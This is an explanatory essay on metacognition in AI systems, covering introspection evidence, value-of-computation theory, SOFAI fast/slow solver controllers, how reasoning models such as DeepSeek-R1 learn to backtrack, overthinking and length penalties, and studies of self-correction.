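Suppose a model sometimes recalls a capital city and sometimes guesses. Researchers might find a pattern in its activations that distinguishes the two, even when the questions look equally hard and the answers are the same. If changing the pattern made the model report that it had guessed, while its answer and the process that produced it stayed the same, the report would depend on something separate from the recall. Disabling the pattern should then make the model's reports unreliable without making its answers worse. If the pattern had the same effects on kinds of recall not used to find it,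 it would be hard to dismiss as a simple trigger or a learned phrase.

A similar dispute arose over animals that seemed to monitor their own uncertainty. Critics proposed simpler explanations, and progress required evidence from the brain as well as behaviour. Language models are easier to study this way because researchers can record and change every activation. In Anthropic's workspace study, for example, researchers read intermediate concepts inside Claude and swapped them for others.

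Outside researchers can run such experiments on open models, but not on Claude, because only Anthropic can inspect its activations. Shiller argues that the most plausible candidates for introspection are among the models that outsiders cannot examine directly. Since simpler explanations account for much of the behaviour of open models, Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

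## Choosing between a fast and a slow solver

A confidence score can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. If low confidence tends to go with wrong answers, a system can answer quickly when its confidence is high and think longer when it is low. Several groups have built this kind of control, in Nelson and Narens's sense, into AI systems by combining a fast solver, a slow solver and a controller that chooses between them.

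### The value of computation

More thinking pays only if it improves the answer by more than it costs. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this idea precise in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) with a quantity called the value of computation:

value of computation = expected worth of the answer after more thought − its worth now − cost of thinking

A system should keep thinking only while the net value of further thinking is positive, then answer. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter by Russell and Wefald, gives two cases in which thinking isn't worthwhile: when the improvement wouldn't make up for the time spent, and when the result couldn't change what the system does. For example, someone who will take an umbrella whatever the forecast has no reason to look it up.

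Suppose model B from the 100-question example is the fast solver. It was right on all 60 of its high-confidence answers but on only 10 of its 40 low-confidence ones. Suppose also that a slow solver gets 95% of the questions right in both groups, and that each use of it carries a penalty equal to a tenth of a right answer. The value of computation is then 0.95 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.60 for a low-confidence answer and 0.95 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.15 for a high-confidence one. The system should therefore use the slow solver on the 40 low-confidence questions and keep the fast solver's answers to the other 60.

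| When the system thinks slowly | Right answers per question | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Only on low-confidence answers | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Without monitoring, the system scores at most 0.85, so monitoring is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.09 per question. Using the slow solver selectively also gives more right answers than always using it, since it would get about 3 of the 60 easy questions wrong. Model A's confidence never varies, so it would have to pick 40 questions at random to send to the slow solver and would score only 0.76.

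These figures use B's true accuracy, which a controller would have to learn from past results. If it relied on B's stated confidence of 60% instead, it would calculate the value of thinking about a doubtful question as 0.25 rather than 0.60, and would still correctly choose the slow solver. But if the penalty for using the slow solver were 0.4, the controller would calculate −0.05 and accept B's answer, even though the true value of thinking would be 0.30. Calibration therefore affects how many questions a controller sends to the slow solver, while sensitivity determines which ones it sends first.

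The slow solver in this example always does the same amount of work, but some methods improve an answer gradually and can stop at any time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give the example of a clinician who has to choose a treatment while delay harms the patient. In one of their models, the net value of thinking for t seconds is

1 − e^(−kt) − ct

where k is how quickly the answer improves and c is the cost of each second. The best time to stop is when another second would add exactly as much as it costs, which is after ln(k/c)/k seconds. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is about 9.2 seconds. Doubling the cost of delay cuts it to 2.2 seconds, and once c reaches k, the clinician should act immediately.

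### SOFAI's two-stage decision

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is the best-developed architecture of this kind. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), a short paper from IBM and several universities, describes its controller, called the metacognitive agent. Every problem first goes to a fast solver, which relies on past experience and takes the same time however large the problem is. The fast solver returns a proposed solution and a confidence score. A slow solver, which reasons about the problem, runs only if the controller calls it.

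The controller uses stored models. The model of self records past decisions, their rewards, the time and memory each solver used, and the resources still available. The model of the world describes the tasks, the environment and the possible actions. A model of others can hold information about other agents. A separate program updates these models in the background.

The controller decides in two stages to avoid unnecessary work on easy cases. The first is a quick check of the fast solver's proposal, which the researchers compare to people's rapid, unconscious assessments. The second is a more careful comparison of the slow solver's expected benefit with the resources it would use.

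Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, applied this to finding routes across a 9 × 9 grid. Each move costs 4 points, and breaking a constraint, for instance by entering a forbidden cell, costs 50. Reaching the goal earns 10. One move in ten fails and may land in a random neighbouring cell. The fast solver chooses the move with the best record in the current cell, weighted by confidence. The slow solver uses a psychological model of choice, in which attention shifts between reaching the goal and respecting the constraints while preferences build up. With the thresholds from the reported experiments, the controller works as follows:

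1. Receive a move and a confidence between 0 and 1 from the fast solver.
2. Accept the move if the system has made more than 200 moves from this cell, the route so far has earned more than 0.8 times the average reward at this point, and confidence is above 0.4. If any of these tests fails, go to the second stage.
3. If the system has used the slow solver in this cell no more than once, choose at random between accepting the fast move and running the slow solver.
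4. Otherwise, calculate the cost of slow thinking as the slow solver's average time per move divided by the time left.
5. Run the slow solver if this cost is at most 1 and the expected gain in reward, divided by the cost, is above 0. If not, accept the fast move.

Suppose the slow solver takes 2 seconds on average and 20 seconds remain, so it would use 0.1 of the remaining time. If the rewards estimated from past results are −60 with the slow solver and −75 with the fast move, the expected gain is 15. Dividing 15 by 0.1 gives 150, and the controller runs the slow solver.

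But dividing by the cost makes no difference when the threshold is 0, because any positive gain divided by a positive cost is still above 0. This version therefore uses the slow solver whenever the expected gain is positive and there is enough time. The 2021 description is closer to the value of computation because it requires the gain to exceed the cost.

The reward test in step 2 also favours worse routes if the program uses the scores as they stand, because every route has a negative score until it reaches the goal. If the average is −20, a route scoring −60 has a ratio of 3 and passes, while a better route scoring −12 has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. The test works as the researchers intended only if the program first converts the penalties into positive scores.

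### Results on grids and plans

Ganapini and colleagues ran each system for 1,000 routes on ten random grids. SOFAI mostly used the slow solver at first, but after about 450 routes it used the fast solver more often. By then, the slow solver's moves had filled the model of self with good examples for the fast solver to use. When the fast solver ran alone, it had only its own poor moves to learn from and kept producing long, low-scoring routes. SOFAI thus turned slow reasoning into fast responses, as AlphaZero does.

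The researchers report that SOFAI earned more reward and took less time than either solver alone. They also found its routes more "human-like" than the fast solver's, but they judged this by comparing the routes with those of the psychological model that SOFAI uses as its slow solver, so some resemblance is to be expected.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which the controller also reviews past routes. After every 25 routes, it takes some recent ones that included fast moves, keeps each up to the first fast move, and has the slow solver redo the rest. If the new routes are better, the controller becomes more likely to use the slow solver. The table shows averages over ten grids, with 500 routes on each.

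| Solver | Moves | Reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 21.6 | −622 | 26 |
| Slow only | 11.5 | −208 | 236 |
| SOFAI | 16.3 | −156 | 100 |

Fabiano and colleagues write that SOFAI did better than either solver on all three measures, but their figures show this only for reward. Its routes were longer than the slow solver's, and it took almost four times as long as the fast one. The rewards also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 283 for SOFAI and 437 for the slow solver. The results do support the claim that SOFAI strikes a good compromise between quality and time, which is what a controller should provide.

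The same article tests SOFAI on planning problems, such as moving blocks into a required arrangement. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model fine-tuned to write plans, and the slow solver was one of two conventional planning programs, FastDownward or LPG. The controller didn't rely on Plansformer's confidence. It simulated each plan to see whether it reached all the goals, and called the slow solver if it did not and there was enough time. These are averages over six kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind and a limit of 60 seconds:

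| Planner | Seconds | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.2 | 71% | 68% |
| FastDownward | 17.1 | 76% | 76% |
| LPG | 0.7 | 100% | 46% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.7 | 84% | 81% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 | 100% | 76% |

The combination worked as intended with FastDownward, taking half as long as FastDownward alone and solving more problems, because FastDownward often ran out of time on the harder ones. LPG, although used as the "slow" solver, was about three times as fast as the "fast" one and never failed. Fabiano and colleagues rate the combination with LPG as the most effective, and its advantage over LPG alone came from Plansformer, whose correct plans were usually also the shortest. A controller can therefore usefully combine solvers with different strengths, whichever is faster.

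### A version for language models

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) adapts SOFAI to use a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. The main addition in this version, SOFAI-LM, is a feedback loop that lets the fast model try again before the controller switches to the slow one.

One task was graph colouring, in which a model must colour points using a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. The controller scored each attempt by the share of connections whose ends had different colours. For example, if one of five connections joins two points of the same colour, the score is 0.8. The controller then told the model which points clashed and asked for another attempt. The other task was fixing faulty programs, for which the controller ran the code on hidden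 tests and reported one that failed. If the model hadn't succeeded after a set number of attempts, up to 15, or had stopped improving, the controller called the reasoning model.

The main experiments used Granite 3.3 8B with its thinking mode off as the fast solver and DeepSeek R1 8B as the slow one. The percentages are the shares of problems solved.

| Task | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
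| Colouring graphs with 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Fixing Python programs | 37% | 70% |
| Fixing C++ programs | 40% | 73% |

SOFAI-LM also took less time on average. Most of the improvement from repeated attempts came within the first five. In Brodsky's article for IBM, *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, project co-leader Francesca Rossi reports that "looping once or twice is often enough".

The comparison favours SOFAI-LM, though, because the reasoning model had one attempt and no feedback, while the fast model could try up to 15 times with an outside check on each attempt. A fairer test would have given the reasoning model the same feedback. The check also tests whether the answer is right, rather than estimating how the model's thinking is going. Such a test is easy for a coloured graph but impossible for most questions people ask a chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that reliable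 feedback helps, but it provides little evidence about self-monitoring.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether seeing the fast model's failed attempts helped the reasoning model. The attempts helped it fix faulty programs but made it worse at graph colouring. The researchers suggest that a failed program often needs only a small repair, while a failed colouring may need a completely new solution. A controller may therefore have to decide what to pass to the slow solver as well as when to switch to it.

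### Switching at a threshold

Other controllers score how the language models themselves assess the problem and switch to slow thinking when the scores cross a threshold. *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?* (Sethi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposed five scores from 0 to 100: confidence that the answer is correct, familiarity, conflicting information, the importance of the problem, and emotional response. Each score combines several factors. For example, importance is a weighted average of the possible consequences, the urgency and how widely the effects would spread.

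Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu (2026) turned the proposal into working software in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*. Several copies of a language model score the question. The program then averages their scores and compares the averages with adjustable thresholds. In fast mode, the copies answer in parallel and the program combines their answers. In slow mode, they work one after another in roles such as domain expert, critic and evaluator, and each sees what the others have written.

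In an example from the 2025 paper, three models have confidence scores of 30, 90 and 25 and conflict scores of 80, 20 and 75. The averages are about 48 for confidence and 58 for conflict. If the conflict threshold were 50, the group would switch to slow thinking, although the second model alone would have answered immediately.

Courchaine and colleagues demonstrated the software on three questions. It answered "What is the capital of California?" quickly, but used slow mode to explain the fast Fourier transform (a method for analysing signals) and to discuss whether people use only 10% of their brains. These choices seem sensible, but the researchers did not test whether switching made answers more accurate. The scores also came from the models themselves, so they may have the same weaknesses as other stated confidence. Sethi and colleagues present the framework as a way to allocate computation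 and do not claim it shows metacognition in the human sense.

SOFAI's first stage also uses thresholds, but its second stage estimates whether slow thinking would help. Low confidence, conflict and high stakes don't show that it would. If someone asks which side a fair coin will land on before betting their savings, the stakes are high and confidence should be low, but no amount of thought will improve the guess. A threshold controller might spend a long time on the question even though the value of computation is negative.

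Some controllers choose a solver before the system has attempted an answer. In *Think²* (2026), the base model first classifies a question as suitable for a direct reply or for a longer cycle of checking and correction, and then answers it. This avoids a wasted fast attempt on questions that are obviously hard. But the controller can use only the question, whereas SOFAI can also use the fast solver's proposed answer and its confidence in that answer. The lily puzzle looks easy, so a controller that sorts questions by appearance might well send it to the fast solver.

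### When confidence is a poor guide

A controller that relies on confidence can't choose well if the confidence carries no information. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) measured how much this matters, using the video game Doom. The fast solvers were small models that choose from a list of options in a single forward pass. They answered 600 questions about situations from recorded games, each time choosing a command such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers. The slow solver, the reasoning model Qwen3.6, got 69% right on its own.

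Bailo sent Qwen3.6 the 30% of answers in which each fast model was least confident, and compared the result with sending it a random 30%.

| Fast model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help on 30% | Advantage over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (base) | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya (typed decisions) | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
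| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |

The least accurate of the four models gained the most, because its confidence best predicted its mistakes. With the other two models at the bottom of the table, the controller did about as well as random choice. Across nine fast models, each tested with two orderings of the options, the rank correlation between AUROC and the advantage over random choice was 0.87. The size of the advantage was less stable. Bailo used one set of games to choose the model and the share of questions to pass to the slow solver, then tested these choices on another set. The advantage was 13 points with the original order of options and 8 with a shuffled order.

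Laya's confidence was high for fights and doors, which the model handled well, and low for exits and items, which it handled badly. This made the confidence useful even though, within each kind of situation, it was at chance in telling correct decisions from mistakes (AUROC 0.52). Confidence that reflects only the kind of question can therefore be enough for control, provided that accuracy varies a lot from one kind to another.

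SOFAI's grid version shows how a formula for confidence can also go wrong. It calculates

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − 0.5)/σ))

where r is how often the system has chosen this move in this cell and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that followed. If the system has chosen a move only 10% of the time and its rewards varied little, with σ = 0.5, confidence is 0.31, below the threshold of 0.4. But if the rewards varied wildly, with σ = 20, confidence rises to 0.495 and the move passes. On a grid where a single mistake costs 50 points, variation of that size is quite possible. SOFAI has some protection because the first stage also checks experience and past reward, but this score would often fail to raise a doubt where one was needed.

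Even with good monitoring, a system can fail if its slow solver gives bad advice or takes too long. Bailo also had the system play Doom live, calling Qwen3.6 when the fast model was unsure or the player was making no progress. The game continued while Qwen3.6 worked, so in the main versions its plans typically took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the scene they were based on. Because its instructions mentioned that some doors need keys, Qwen3.6 often treated ordinary closed doors as locked and sent the player to look for a key.

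For comparison, Bailo kept the same triggers but replaced the slow thinking with a fixed command to explore. With the typed-decisions version of Laya, both systems covered the same area on average. The fixed command led to more opened doors (9.7 per game against 8.0) but also more deaths (2.7 against 1.3). Each version played only three games and none reached the exit, so the difference in deaths may be due to chance. In this test, much of the benefit seems to have come from interrupting a stuck fast solver rather than from the slow solver's ideas.

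### Who decides how long to think about thinking?

A more general objection is that estimating the value of computation itself takes computation and time, however good the confidence signal is. It seems that a system should make the estimate only if it is worth the time, but working that out takes further computation, which may not be worth the time either. If every decision to think required another decision to justify it, the system would never start solving the problem.

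One reply is to end the series with a fixed rule that takes little enough computation to use every time. Horvitz and Breese divide the total time into three parts: solving the problem, planning how to solve it, and working out how much time to spend on each. They treat the third part as a small constant, because their formulas give the answer directly from a few numbers. In their example, it takes a hundredth of a second to calculate that the system should think for 9.2 seconds. When the aim is to finish as soon as possible, the rule is to keep planning as long as another second of planning saves more than a second of solving. Somebody still has to measure how quickly answers improve and how much value is lost through delay, but they can do so in advance.

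Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* describes a game-playing program that values each step of its search as if it were the last, which avoids having to consider all the steps that might follow. The program soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, at Othello while examining far fewer positions, although both programs evaluated positions in the same way. The paper also shows that the assumption behind this rule is false in general. For example, two checks might change the choice of move only if the program did both. Each check has no value when treated as the last step, so the program does neither.

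A system can also learn a rule from experience. SOFAI does this in a modest way when it reviews past routes and adjusts how readily its controller calls the slow solver. With a learned rule, a system does most of its thinking about thinking in advance and uses the result on many later problems. In the 100-question example, selective thinking gains 0.09 per question. If running a learned controller reduced that gain by 0.01 and training it took resources worth 900 right answers, the gains would make up for the training after 11,250 questions. But a rule learned on one kind of problem may fail on another.

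Both replies show how a system can avoid the regress, but neither guarantees that it will think for the ideal length of time, and it may not need to. If a rule that takes little computation missed a random 10 of model B's 40 doubtful answers, the system would still score 0.88, not counting the rule's own computation, compared with 0.85 for always thinking slowly. The regress ends with the people who choose the rule or decide how long to train it. They can put the rule in a separate controller or train a reasoning model to adjust its own effort.

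## How reasoning models control their own thinking

SOFAI uses a separate program to determine when to think slowly, but in a reasoning model, the network that generates the chain of thought also determines when to check a step, drop an approach or stop. A model can learn to do this from rewards for right answers, so nobody has to write rules for it.

### Learning to backtrack

The best-documented case is R1-Zero, a model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its developers took a base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The prompt told the model to reason before answering. The reward was

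reward = accuracy + format

where accuracy depended on whether the final answer was right, and format on whether the model had marked off its reasoning and its answer as instructed. The content of the reasoning earned nothing. The team also skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions by people, which often leave out checks and second thoughts.

The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training method compared them with one another:

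advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / their standard deviation

If four attempts are right and every attempt is in the correct format, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, checking becomes more common, even though nobody told the model to check.

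During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check results and try other approaches. It also suddenly started using the word "wait" much more. In an example from the paper, it squares both sides of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, squares again to get a fourth-degree equation, and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation.

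The base model may already have been able to do these things. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds, and found a vector for each kind that pushes the base model towards producing it. Then, as the base model solved problems, they added one of these vectors to its activations wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token. They used the reasoning model's activations to pick which vector to add.

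For the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this combination closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although it steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. The base models could apparently already carry out most of the steps, and training had mostly taught them when to use each one. For four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the combination closed only 11% of the gap, which suggests that imitation had taught them new ways of reasoning. In this experiment, the reasoning model, not the base model, still decided when to use each step.

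*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model's activations that makes the reasoning model fine-tuned from it backtrack, but does not have this effect on the base model. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning improves base models that already verify, backtrack, set sub-goals and work backwards from the goal, but does little for models without these behaviors.

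### Does "wait" improve the answer?

DeepSeek's method gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, whether or not the token helped. A model could therefore pick up useless habits along with useful ones, so a phrase becoming more common during training doesn't show that it helps.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, stopped two small reasoning models from producing about 30 words that often begin a reflective sentence, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Both models could still check and revise their work. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 38.7% to 41.5% accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge and from 21.6% to 23.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on easier school mathematics. The smaller model fell from 15.1% to 10.1%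 on AIME.

So the words are distinct from the checking. It is less clear that banning the words improves reasoning, because Yu and colleagues cut responses off at 4,096 tokens. Reasoning models often need more than that for competition problems, so some of the gain may have come from shorter responses that finished within the limit.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how whole sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They took 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model and, at each sentence, had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it, so that it wrote a replacement. They then compared the final answers, using only replacements that differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, changed the final answers more than sentences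 that recalled facts or did calculations. This is good evidence that backtracking affects the answer, at least in this model. But the measure counts any change, so a sentence that leads the model away from the right answer scores as highly as one that leads it there.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether models benefit from changing strategy partway through their reasoning. GPT-4o searched more than a million chains of thought for such changes and found them in only about 6%. The table shows how often the smallest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right.

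| Task | Share with a change of strategy | Right without a change | Right with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour (sliding blocks) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all three tasks, the model was right 16.4% of the time without a change of strategy and 2.6% with one, but this comparison is misleading because most of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. A better comparison is between attempts at the same mathematics problem, where those with a change of strategy were about 8 percentage points less likely to succeed. However, a model may change strategy because an attempt is already going badly, so the change could help even if such attempts succeed less often. The results are evidence against the idea that sudden insights explain how well reasoning models perform, but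 they don't show that changing strategy is harmful.

The timing of a check also seems to matter. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. The models usually continued reasoning, producing between 17% and 48% of their tokens after that point. More than 90% of these further reflections reached the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The extra reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

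Checks on individual steps look more useful. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined cases where a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, and found that 64% of the steps were right before the correction and 84% after. The study by Kang and colleagues would miss much of this benefit, because correcting a step before the model reaches any answer improves the first answer.

Kang and colleagues also found that reflection is useful as training material. They cut solutions off after the first through sixth appearance of the right answer and trained two models on each set, keeping the total number of tokens equal. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 points from later corrections. The researchers suggest that repeated reflections expose a model to several routes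 to the same answer.

### Thinking too long and giving up too soon

Human learners generally spend longer on difficult items, but reasoning models only partly do the same. The models that Kang and colleagues tested took longer to reach a first answer on hard problems but rechecked their answers more on easy ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) seems to contradict the rechecking result, because it found that words such as "wait" appear more often on harder sets of problems. But it counted those words across the whole response, including the search for a first answer, where most of the work on hard problems happens.

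Models also misjudge which kinds of question need thought. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of straightforward solutions and solutions with backtracking. By default, they backtracked too much on factual questions, where it made their answers worse, and too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped. The choice often depended on the opening word, which is a very crude way to control effort. Responses that began with "Okay" or "Alright" backtracked and were much longer, while other openings could lead to quite different reasoning about the same question.

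Poor allocation does more harm when several problems share a token budget. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for two problems. It solves the easy one in 1,000, and every 1,000 tokens it spends on the hard one adds 5 percentage points to its chance of solving it. If the model spends another 4,000 tokens confirming the easy answer, it lowers its chance of solving the hard problem by 20 points and gains almost nothing.

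The reward formula helps explain why models overthink. If all 16 attempts at an easy question are right, they all earn the same reward, whether they take 500 tokens or 5,000, so training on that question doesn't favor shorter answers. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the finished model, R1, still overthinks simple questions, although it generally uses fewer tokens on them than on hard ones.

The obvious remedy is to charge for length. In its simplest form, the reward becomes

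reward = accuracy − λ × (tokens / 1,000)

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the price of thinking. With λ = 0.1, a right answer earns 0.95 if it takes 500 tokens and 0.50 if it takes 5,000, so the model learns to answer easy questions briefly.

The same token penalty can teach a model to give up on hard questions. Suppose working through a problem takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds a quarter of the time, while an immediate guess takes 200 tokens and is always wrong. With λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, working earns 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55 on average and guessing earns −0.02, so training favours guessing. With λ = 0.02, working earns 0.09 and guessing earns −0.004, so training favours working. λ corresponds to the term for time spent in Russell and Wefald's value of computation, except that the model learns when thinking is worthwhile instead of calculating it each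 time.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* combines a length penalty with an adaptive penalty for excessive reflection. *Think²* describes AdaCoT, a 2025 method by Lou and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to write a chain of thought.

Others leave the model unchanged and interrupt its reasoning. Kang and colleagues stopped their models once a few plausible answers had appeared. This saved 24.5% of the tokens on five mathematical tests and reduced accuracy by no more than 2.9%. That loss is about as large as the whole benefit they had measured from reflecting after the first answer. Stopping early is worthwhile when tokens are expensive, but it doesn't identify the few reflections that matter.

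Commercial models give customers some control over how much the model thinks, through thinking modes and effort settings. Turning thinking off to save money may also make a model less likely to correct its own errors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors in answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. The 14-billion-parameter version recovered 84% of the time in thinking mode and 12% of the time in non-thinking mode.

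### Correcting mistakes

Whether a model gains from reviewing its answers depends on how many it fixes and how many it spoils:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × fraction of those fixed) − (share right × fraction of those spoiled)

When a model is usually right, wrongly changing even a small share of its correct answers can cancel the benefit of fixing its errors. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time gains 2.5 percentage points by fixing half of its errors, but loses that gain if it also changes about 2.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

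*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the models of the time failed this test. The researchers asked each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again. In one condition, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. In the other, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

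| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without help | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. Under this procedure, a model never revises a right answer, so its accuracy can't fall. Without the key, the models could improve some answers but couldn't tell which ones needed improving. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models were capable of control, but their monitoring was too poor to guide it.

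An experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro shows how a model can gain from reviewing its answers even when its monitoring is poor. They gave small models each problem a second time, with an added sentence telling them to reconsider. On mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. The rate was 23% in both directions, so accuracy rose only because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that began with 95% accuracy would drop to about 74%. The gain was larger when the model's token probabilities indicated uncertainty, so it makes sense to ask for a review only in those cases.

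Tsui tested whether models fail to correct errors because they can't recognise them. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. For example, a user might ask for 1 + 1 and suggest that the answer is 3, or the model's own response might begin by giving 3 as the answer. He measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

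If a model corrects 60% of the user's errors but only 30% of its own, which is half the rate, its blind spot is 50%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models often failed to correct mistakes in their own text that they could correct in the user's.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The blind spot seems to come from the training data. In the ordinary instruction data that Tsui examined, the typical response contained no words of correction, whereas typical responses in two large collections of reasoning data contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

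Training has therefore changed how models handle errors since 2023, but Tsui's test doesn't measure everything that Huang's did. Every response in it contained an error, so a model that treated every response as wrong would score very well. The test measures whether a model will revisit an answer, but not whether it can tell which answers need revisiting. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the ones a model makes naturally. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, presented as if they came from the user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answers to the rest.

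Tsui's results suggest that having a model review its work as though someone else had written it could help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes doing this in a new session. It summarises earlier research as showing that asking a model to fix its own work within the same conversation is "unreliable at best and harmful at worst". That research mostly concerns prompted models, and Tsui's figure of 64.5% comes from models without reasoning training, so the warning may apply less to reasoning models.

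### A prompt to plan, monitor and evaluate

Developers can also ask for this kind of control in a prompt. *Think²* uses a prompt based on the work of the psychologist Ann Brown, who divided the regulation of thinking into planning, monitoring and evaluation. The prompt instructs the model to restate the task and outline a plan, track its reasoning and look for errors as it works, and then review the result.

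The researchers tried the prompt on two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama-3, which has no reasoning training, and Qwen3 in its thinking mode. They also tested it with their router, which uses the long prompt only for questions the model labels "slow". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of their tests. CorrectBench tests whether models can find and correct errors, and MBPP tests whether they can write short programs.

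| Model and test | Direct answer | "Step by step" prompt | Brown prompt | Brown prompt with router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, school mathematics | 80.7 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3, CorrectBench | 52.9 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3, school mathematics | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3, CorrectBench | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3, MBPP | 74.9 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 75.9 |

The prompt made Llama-3 considerably worse at school mathematics. The researchers suspect that following the format distracted it from the problem. On CorrectBench, Llama-3 did better with the prompt than when answering directly, but telling it to work step by step helped more. Qwen3 handled the prompt without trouble but did little better with it than with step-by-step reasoning.

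Volunteers nevertheless strongly preferred the responses to the Brown prompt. They compared 580 pairs of Qwen3's responses to school mathematics and CorrectBench questions without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Leaving out ties, they judged the Brown responses more trustworthy 84% of the time and more self-aware just as often. But the Brown prompt was more accurate than step-by-step reasoning by less than half a point on CorrectBench and less than a point on mathematics. Most of the preference must therefore come from how the responses read. A response that describes its own checks may look more trustworthy even if the checks did nothing to improve it.

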